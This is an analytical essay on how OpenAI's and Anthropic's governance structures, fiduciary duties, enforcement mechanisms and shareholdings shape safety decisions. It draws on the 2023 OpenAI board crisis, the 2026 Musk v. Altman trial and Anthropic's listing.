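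The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and the new board promised an independent review. Ronan Farrow, a journalist who investigated the episode, said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving.

These concessions did not last long, and Altman lost little by them. He rejoined the board in March 2024, as soon as the review ended. The employees' letter had proposed Taylor as a director, and jurors in 2026 saw text messages in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed new board members. The board had given way on the main question of who would run the company, and its opponents had some influence over who would oversee Altman next.

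### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published, it found that:

- the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal";
- their public statement accurately described their decision and reasons;
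- the cause was a breakdown in trust, and not concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances;
- they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders, and without giving Altman a chance to respond;
- they had not expected to destabilise the company.

In the summary, OpenAI accepted that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman, even though its new board supported him. This is useful evidence that the directors did not lose for lack of legal authority.

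The summary is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct. The committee that commissioned the review had two members, both directors who had joined in the settlement that brought him back. Farrow reports that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. In a *New Yorker* passage quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings, and another source called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge it.

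### Disputed testimony about safety approvals

Accounts from the 2026 trial do not fit easily with the finding that safety was not the cause. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. In his memo, Sutskever made the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023.

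Under questioning, Sutskever could not support the accusation from his own knowledge. He had relied on Murati and had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal advice Altman had supposedly misreported. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

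The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. However, Musk's side was paying Schizer, and he answered on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. The best evidence is therefore Murati's sworn account of what Altman told her, which doesn't establish that the model skipped the review.

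Two other episodes are about what the board knew. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised the release of a model in India through Microsoft without initial approval from the safety board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* identifies the model as GPT-4 and lists the release among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it.

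Several of these witnesses had interests in the case. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever's criticism of Altman may carry more weight because he still owns a stake in OpenAI and thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees. When asked in court about the four former colleagues who had testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports.

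### Was it about candour or safety?

Most of the testimony supports the board's original explanation. Toner said a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, rather than any single act, led to the dismissal. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". No witness has said the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular model.

But candour and safety overlap when the board is responsible for safety. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. If a chief executive misreports whether a model needs a safety review, the directors cannot tell whether they should intervene. They can reasonably see the misreporting as a reason to dismiss him even if the model is harmless.

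The episode is therefore only indirect evidence about how a board would fare if it tried to block a dangerous release. The board would have a more specific reason to give, and some employees might side with it. But managers could dispute the technical evidence, and the release might be worth billions of dollars to employees and investors.

### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

The structure arguably failed even though its main protections were all in place. A lawful majority made the decision, the independent directors had no equity and owed their duty to the mission, and a cap still limited investors' returns. Yet the directors lost within five days to people who had no formal vote.

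Microsoft's offer was especially damaging because it took away the board's last resort, which was to close the company. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her position was coherent, because a charity set up to make AI safe might rather close its business than let it become dangerous. However, closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work if most of the staff then resumed it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

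Microsoft did not need to threaten to withhold computing power, because it could wait while the board risked losing OpenAI's employees. Nadella testified that he worried about employees leaving in large numbers, and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or to Musk's AI company. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* also reports him saying that Microsoft's position in the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI collapsed.

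Others think the structure gave the directors the authority they needed and they used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo recommended that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had, and he had checked almost none of what Murati told him. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Nadella learned of it only after the decision, and said he could not get a clear explanation from the directors.

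Choosing Murati to replace Altman was probably the directors' most damaging mistake. Her complaints had helped persuade them to remove him, but she did not tell employees this, and she pressed the board for a fuller justification. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and feared the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors should have found out whether Murati would defend the decision in public before appointing her.

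A better-prepared board might have won. If the directors had investigated first, published specific examples and appointed somebody who agreed with them, many employees might have waited before signing. But each extra interview would have increased the chance that Altman heard about the plan and organised his supporters before the vote.

Both explanations are partly true, but the structural weakness seems more important than the directors' mistakes. To succeed, the board needed a careful secret inquiry, a willing successor, a persuasive public explanation and a patient investor, whereas Altman needed only the loyalty of most employees and an employer willing to hire them. The directors made some avoidable mistakes, but the board's control was weak because it could work only if they made almost none.

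### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, never obtained the control they sought. They spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. DeepMind's managers told employees in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

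Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind outright, so DeepMind could do very little lawfully without its owner's consent. The founders could have threatened to leave, and many researchers might have followed them. But DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, Alphabet waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year, and few other organisations could have paid for its research. Google could simply decline to sign, without having to dismiss anybody or win a public argument.

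Google also had a reasonable argument for keeping control of DeepMind, since it had paid for years of research and its stockholders might have objected if it had handed control of the results to an independent body. But this arrangement left Google supervising itself. Olson reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

OpenAI's directors had formal control but could not keep it, whereas DeepMind's founders sought control after selling the company. The lesson from DeepMind is that founders who want protected governance should write it into the terms before they take the money. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this to some extent, although each has renegotiated its structure or added to it while raising more money.

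### Warning signs at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares the two companies' present structures with the conditions that made control fragile in these disputes.

| Warning sign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employees could leave together and continue the work elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Employees have large gains that a dispute could endanger | Yes, and a listing may follow in 2027 | Yes, and the share price would react at once |
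| A major technology partner also holds a large stake | Yes, Microsoft | Yes, Google and Amazon, without ordinary votes |
| Overseers depend on managers for much of their information | Yes | Yes |
| No publicly known successor would defend a dismissal | Yes | Yes |
| Overseers must still ask the owner of the capital for their basic rights | No | No |

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreements mostly strengthened the Foundation's legal rights, which were not the weakness in the 2023 dispute. The directors gave up their seats in that dispute, but the board's legal powers did not change. Resignations by Foundation directors do not require notice to California's attorney general, so a similar settlement could presumably happen again before the attorney general had time to intervene.

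The present board is also less likely to start such a dispute. Four votes out of six were enough to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI Group's board is now larger, so more directors would have to agree. Most of the current directors joined after he returned, and he is a director again. This board should be more stable and experienced than the old one, but that may also make it slower to challenge him.

Anthropic's Trust has not faced a comparable public dispute, so it is unknown whether its control would hold in one. If the four directors it elects used their majority to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the other founders and most employees objected, they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They could also try to assemble the large stockholder majority that can override the Trust, starting from the founders' 50.1%, an option OpenAI's employees did not have.

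Anthropic may have one advantage because it works with more than one large technology partner. Google and Amazon might compete to hire departing staff, but if one sided with the founders, the other could help keep the company running. This is speculative, and both might back whichever side seemed more likely to keep the researchers.

Giving the overseers more approval rights would do little to reduce most of these risks. A successor who had agreed in advance to serve after a contested dismissal would help more, as would a supply contract that guaranteed computing power throughout a leadership dispute. The overseers could also tell employees beforehand what evidence they would publish if they removed the chief executive.

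## What directors must weigh and who can enforce it

Even directors who cannot easily be removed need a lawful reason for their decisions. Understanding their duty requires knowing what they must consider, what they may not consider, and who has standing, the right to take them to court if they fail. If nobody outside the boardroom has standing, compliance with even a strict duty depends on the directors' own consciences.

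### A nonprofit director's duty

The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. Under the 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, they must further the mission and act with loyalty and care. They may treat money only as a means to further the mission. A director can want the business to earn more because the Foundation could spend its share on medical research, but not because Microsoft or the employees would be richer.

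OpenAI's mission includes the "safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Because the mission covers distribution as well as safety, a director could sincerely favour releasing a model early so that many people would benefit from it.

Since the beneficiaries are all of humanity, no one person can easily claim to represent them in court. Delaware law gives that role to the state's attorney general.

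### The balancing duty in Delaware law

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people the corporation affects, and its stated public benefit. It does not rank the three or set how much weight each must get, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts and both comply.

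The same section protects directors in several ways:

- They owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or feel the effects of the company's conduct.
- A balancing decision satisfies their duty if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director's balancing decision a conflicted one.
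- Failing to balance does not by itself count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise.

Delaware allows a charter to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If the charter has this protection, a stockholder who proved that the directors had failed to balance competing interests might win a court order but no money from them.

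Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, $2 million buys about 18,000 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company. OpenAI is unlisted, so its stockholders would need 2%, or about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

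A listing therefore lets many more stockholders sue. They still have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, and most of them bought the stock to make money.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors have the balancing duty in most matters, but the company's charter makes an exception for safety and security. On these issues they may consider only the mission, and the charter expressly excludes stockholders' financial gain. The same rule applies to decisions by members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this rule a condition of not objecting to the 2025 restructuring.

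The memorandum links the rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change the usual arrangement in which the board manages the company. A stockholder might argue that a charter cannot remove section 365's balancing requirement. The attorneys general presumably thought the rule was valid, but a court would make the final decision.

The rule does not oblige directors to choose the safest option. They can still weigh a model's benefits to its users. They might also argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research or keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. Those arguments could be sincere, but they could also bring stockholders' interests back into the decision in the name of the mission.

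The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, partly sets out what the mission requires. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish this document and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but points out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

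### What counts as "safety and security"?

The memorandum gives examples of "safety and security issues" but does not define the term. The examples are the decisions SSC members make in that role and the board's decisions on "such matters". The SSC's authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which the memorandum quotes in part. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the full resolution.

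The missing definition matters because the directors' duty depends on whether a decision counts as a safety decision. Stopping the release of a model that could help someone build a weapon plainly does. The annual budget for safety research, a contract that commits OpenAI to deliver a model by a certain date, and lobbying against a safety law are harder to classify, though each could affect public safety as much as a release does. If the directors call such a decision commercial, they may weigh the stockholders' profits.

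Not For Private Gain identifies lobbying as the most concerning example and criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering it. The memorandum also does not name anyone to settle disagreements about classification. The directors presumably decide for themselves which of their duties applies, and outsiders might learn of their choice only if a dispute reached court.

OpenAI can reasonably argue for some flexibility, because new risks could fall outside a fixed list. But it could publish a broad definition with examples and require the board to record its reasons whenever it treats a borderline issue as commercial.

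### An example: a release worth $5 billion

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend three more months testing it. Waiting would reduce the company's value by $5 billion, and users would lose benefits worth $1 billion beyond what they would have paid. Releasing the model now might cause an accident that costs the public $200 billion, and the extra testing would prevent that accident. One team of testers puts the chance of the accident at 1% and another at 5%, so the expected harm is $2 billion or $10 billion.

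A director with the balancing duty who weighs every dollar equally would count $6 billion in favour of release. She would release the model if she accepted the first team's estimate and delay it if she accepted the second's.

The mission-only rule excludes the $5 billion. Only the users' $1 billion counts in favour of release, so she would delay on either estimate.

By contrast, a director of a nonprofit that owns 26% of the company, as the Foundation did when the restructuring closed, might count the nonprofit's $1.3 billion share of the $5 billion, which it could spend on its charitable purpose. With the users' $1 billion, the total is $2.3 billion, just enough to favour release if the chance of an accident is 1%.

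| Duty | Counted in favour of release | Release if the chance of an accident is below |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing, with equal weights | $6 billion | 3% |
| Nonprofit's charitable purpose | $2.3 billion | 1.15% |
| Mission only | $1 billion | 0.5% |

The choice of duty makes a difference to a careful director only when a profitable release carries a modest risk, not when the risk is clearly large or clearly tiny. The figures also show why it matters whether a director may count the Foundation's own gains. The mission-only rule excludes stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder, so directors should probably leave its $1.3 billion gain out of a safety decision. A director who sits on both boards might be tempted to include it.

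Real directors would not have such neat figures, and a court would not redo the calculation. Under the balancing duty, a court would probably uphold either decision if the directors had read both teams' findings and had no conflict of interest. A mission-only director who wanted to release could say she found the lower estimate more convincing and thought even that too high, because the rule limits the reasons she may use but still lets her decide which evidence to believe.

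### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity, which gives them some influence over the business. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if Foundation directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Either would breach the Foundation directors' duty.

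The restructuring agreements add more specific powers. The memorandum with California provides for:

- **Meetings.** Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter or more often if needed. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.
- **Notice.** The Foundation's 21-day notice of a major change, such as a change of control, does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, with no set number of days.
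- **Experts.** The consultants whom the attorney general can hire at the Foundation's expense are for the transactions that need 21 days' notice.
- **A court.** The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's written consent.

These terms make enforcement easier, because a missed notice is simpler to prove than a breach of loyalty. Not For Private Gain suggests that the state may now oversee OpenAI more actively than before 2025, even though the nonprofit's control of the business has narrowed.

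However, the attorneys general cannot replace a director, halt a model or veto a transaction on their own authority. The memorandum sets no fines and does not require notice of a model release. The paid experts are for major transactions, so California would apparently have to pay for its own technical advice on whether a model was safe.

State oversight is also slow. Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year and involved outside lawyers and a financial adviser, whereas a company may decide on a release within days. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). The two states are therefore better placed to stop a slow weakening of the Foundation's rights than a hurried release.

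### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself by suing in 2024, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

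Musk's standing was open to question because a donor who makes an outright gift usually has no right to supervise how the charity uses it, a job that belongs to the attorney general. Musk argued that he had given $38 million for charitable purposes, and his case depended on showing that this created a trust he could enforce. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the money had gone through an intermediary, which complicated his position as a donor.

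On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so he won none of the remedies he sought. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. The cutoff dates for the three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had come earlier.

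Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to the company to know much sooner. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. (The appeal that International Business Times reported later that summer was in a separate case about trade secrets, brought by his company xAI.)

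Musk is right that the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but that is not evidence that he would have won. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business, and one of them said it had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. In their view, a charity can own a profitable company without abandoning its purpose.

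The time limits on suing are a serious obstacle to challenging gradual change. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years. A donor may struggle to show harm after the first step, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious. The attorneys general negotiated the mission-only rule and the other 2025 concessions without going to trial.

### Who could enforce Anthropic's purpose?

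Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. The duty it describes for directors has no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule, so Anthropic's directors may weigh stockholders' profits even when they decide about safety.

Now that Anthropic is listed, any stockholder or group with $2 million of stock meets the minimum holding to sue over how the board balances competing interests. That could include an employee who thinks the board is neglecting safety or a fund that thinks it is neglecting profit. The same legal test would apply to both, and it favors the directors, so either would probably lose unless the board had ignored the issue or had a conflict of interest.

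The Trust can replace directors whose decisions it dislikes, which is a more practical remedy than suing. It might not be able to sue, since its Class T shares have no economic rights and presumably little or no market value. No attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, and the public cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. People injured by a model could still sue under ordinary liability law, but only for the injury.

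NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts stockholder value in the near term. A stockholder who complained about such a delay would find it hard to claim that the company had not disclosed the risk.

But the prospectus also protects Anthropic if it falls short of its purpose. It includes the warning "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Companies routinely include warnings of both kinds to reduce the risk of lawsuits, so neither is good evidence of what the board would do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a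 better test for investors, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

### Has the balancing duty changed a board's decision?

Evidence that the duty changed a decision would have to show that directors turned down a profitable option they would have accepted without the duty. Mentioning the company's public benefit when announcing a cautious choice is not enough, since the same directors might have made that choice at an ordinary company.

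In La Nación's version of *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers what Twitter's directors could have done if they had thought Elon Musk unfit to police a public forum. Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation rather than an ordinary company, its directors could also have weighed the effect on the public, but one cannot know whether they would have done so.

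There are also few listed public benefit corporations to learn from. All are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies such as Warby Parker, which sells eyewear, do not face decisions about catastrophic risk. Even a long record of good behaviour at such companies would be weak evidence about an AI developer with billions of dollars at stake.

Defenders of the form reply to critics that it is mainly meant to protect directors who choose safety, not to compel them to do so. The Philadelphia Inquirer says it frees directors to favour public goals even when this hurts sales or profits. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, calls it "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with wider aims and approves of OpenAI's use of it.

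This is a good defence of the balancing duty, especially when someone offers to buy the company. The protection adds less in everyday decisions, because the business judgment rule already lets an ordinary board justify most delays as good for the company in the long run. It also equally protects directors who choose profit, provided they first consider the public. The duty will therefore make little difference at Anthropic unless the directors already want to put safety first.

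OpenAI's mission-only rule is meant to compel directors, so this defence does not cover it. If directors delayed a safety measure to protect revenue, they would break the rule even if they had weighed the public interest carefully. To prove it, the Foundation or an attorney general would need evidence of the directors' actual reasons, and directors who know the rule are unlikely to write down that they were protecting revenue.

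## How profit rights and shareholdings affect safety decisions

A duty that lets directors choose safety achieves little if they prefer growth, and money can influence that preference. An analyst can look for this influence by estimating how much each influential group would gain from a single decision, such as releasing a model two months early, and checking whether the people who make the decision share in that gain.

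### Who gains if a model ships sooner

Suppose an early release would raise a company's value by 1%. For OpenAI, the table below uses the $852 billion valuation and the stakes at the close of the October 2025 restructuring. Later share sales have probably diluted those stakes. For Anthropic, it uses the listing price of $83 a share. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that the seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at that price. The whole company was therefore worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price.

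| Holder | Stake | Gain from a 1% rise | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $2.2 billion | The charity |
| Microsoft | 27% | $2.3 billion | Microsoft's stockholders |
| OpenAI's employees and other investors | 47% | $4.0 billion | Themselves |
| Anthropic's co-founders | About 10% | $1.5 billion | Themselves ($0.3 billion) and charity, if they keep their pledges |
| Anthropic's trustees | None | Nothing | Nobody |

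At OpenAI, the largest sum goes to people with no formal say over releases, though employees showed in 2023 that they can defeat a board. According to Transformer, Altman took no equity in the restructured company, so he had less to gain directly than most of his staff. Anthropic's trustees are the only people in the table who have power over a board and nothing to gain from the share price.

### The profit cap

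OpenAI's 2019 structure limited investors' profits to at most 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investment earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

The cap was supposed to weaken the pressure for profit and give the public most of the money if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Other terms supported it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that one partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits, and that OpenAI promised not to give investors commercial licences for artificial general intelligence.

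A cap on returns of 100 times the original investment hardly changes what an investor wants. Suppose an early release would raise the value of a $10 million investment from $200 million to $220 million. The investor gains $20 million with or without the cap. The cap matters only if the investment might one day be worth more than $1 billion.

OpenAI's profit cap was also far from limiting the returns of much larger investors such as Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could have received $1.3 trillion before reaching a 100-fold limit. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion, or about ten times its investment. OpenAI's value would have had to grow nearly tenfold again, to almost $5 trillion, before the cap reduced Microsoft's return.

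A low cap would have had more effect. With a cap of three times the investment, the investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $30 million. Once the stake was worth that much, the investor would gain nothing from further growth but could still lose the whole stake in a serious accident, and so would have a good reason to want more testing. But few people would fund a risky start-up if their returns were capped so low, so a cap low enough to encourage caution also makes it hard to raise money.

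The 100-fold cap was therefore more a plan for sharing very large profits than a way to slow releases. It still had value, because if the $10 million investment had grown to $5 billion, the nonprofit would have received $4 billion.

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI was replacing "our current complex capped-profit" with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He called this a simplification, not a sale, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. OpenAI had also argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of developing artificial general intelligence. Some former employees disagreed. In a court filing on their behalf, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig stressed the limits OpenAI had accepted as a nonprofit.

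Even a cap too high to influence existing investors could put off new ones, because venture capital funds expect most of their investments to disappoint and rely on one or two huge successes, which are the cases a cap affects. Investors may also have disliked the complexity. Removing the cap probably made fundraising easier without making existing investors much more impatient for releases. The nonprofit lost the most, because it gave up its claim to all returns above the cap.

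### The Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation received ordinary stock in place of that claim, along with a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times*. The filing valued the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

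The fairness of this exchange is disputed. Transformer reports that Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, because it was giving up the profits from the most successful outcomes. OpenAI pointed to the warrant but did not say publicly how many shares it covered.

Another objection is that a charity funded by company stock benefits financially when the company grows. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion on its equity alone. That is more than 30 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. It also exceeds the $1 billion minimum the Foundation planned to spend in 2026, as reported in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

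The Foundation has also promised $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and preparation for biological threats. By December 2026 it had approved about $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). To pay the rest, it will presumably have to sell shares or receive dividends, and a higher share price would make that easier.

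The warrant could add to the pressure because it becomes far more valuable if OpenAI reaches the milestone. When the company is just short of that milestone, a profitable release might bring the Foundation a large block of extra shares.

There are some good replies to this objection. The Foundation's directors cannot keep its gains, and the mission-only rule should make them disregard those gains in safety decisions. The old nonprofit also had an interest in growth, since it received whatever investors earned above the cap. But that claim would have paid out only after extraordinary success, whereas the Foundation's stock gains value with every profitable release. This gives the Foundation a financial interest in ordinary commercial decisions, which the old nonprofit mostly lacked.

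The Foundation could reduce its financial interest in OpenAI's growth by gradually selling OpenAI stock and buying other assets. But it would then have fewer votes to stop other stockholders from removing a director.

### What loosens and what tightens the pressure at Anthropic

The trustees have no financial stake, which is the clearest financial protection at either company, but some people with influence over the board do. Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board's nominating committee, is one of the seven founders, whose stakes average about $21 billion each.

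Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. An average founder who did so would keep about $4 billion. The pledge therefore removes most of a founder's private gain from an early release, but still leaves a large amount. A founder who cares about the causes might also want a higher share price to give them more. About half of the employees also take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the stock they pledge to charity.

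Anthropic has committed another 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a Public Benefit Fund. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic. The board may add another 2% of shares each time the valuation rises by 50% past a set baseline. The fund could do a lot of good, but it gives nobody a reason to delay a release. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it will have more to spend if the company grows.

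The listing did more to reduce pressure from investors. Anthropic sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion and raised $26 billion more in a private placement. It already held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. With this much money, Anthropic does not need to please any one investor to survive the next year.

In other ways, the listing tied safety decisions more closely to financial interests. Stockholders can now react to a delay within minutes, and employees can see the effect on their own wealth. The private placement also gave stakes to several companies that sell chips or computing power, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft. These companies gain from Anthropic's growth both as stockholders and as suppliers.

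Anthropic's computing commitments probably add the most pressure. The Korea Times puts them at nearly $900 billion, and thezvi at roughly $800 billion. A *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes says about $450 billion of this is for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage".

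If Anthropic spread the $450 billion in cloud payments evenly, it would pay between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, cloud payments alone could take most of its revenue, although revenue was growing quickly and the payments may be smaller in the early years.

The effect on safety decisions depends on the length of the delay. Anthropic could easily afford to postpone one release by two months. At the average rate, its cloud payments for that period would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion, while its cash in June plus the listing proceeds comes to nearly $240 billion, and its existing models would continue to earn money. Slowing down for two years while rivals improved their models would be much harder, because Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power on the assumption that sales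 will keep growing.

Profit rights and shareholdings are one possible reason for Anthropic's position on slowing frontier development. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. However, Anthropic might take the same position simply because it fears that less careful companies would overtake it.

OpenAI has similar obligations. As part of the 2025 restructuring, it committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

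### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Foundations control some European companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Much of the evidence that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites on such companies comes from *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen. Their work suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers is valuable, and that these companies flourish when the directors think of themselves as "virtual owners" of the business.

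OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have one of these qualities. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have reason to feel like owners but have little distance from the company. Anthropic's trustees have more distance, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that people with one-year terms will come to feel like owners. When the paper was published in March 2025, two trustees had left and had not been replaced.

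This research cannot show that foundation control makes a company safer. It compares existing companies, so it cannot fully separate the effect of foundation control from other differences between companies that have it and companies that don't. It is also mostly about financial success and long-term commitment, and a company could do well on both without ever giving up a profitable product to protect the public.

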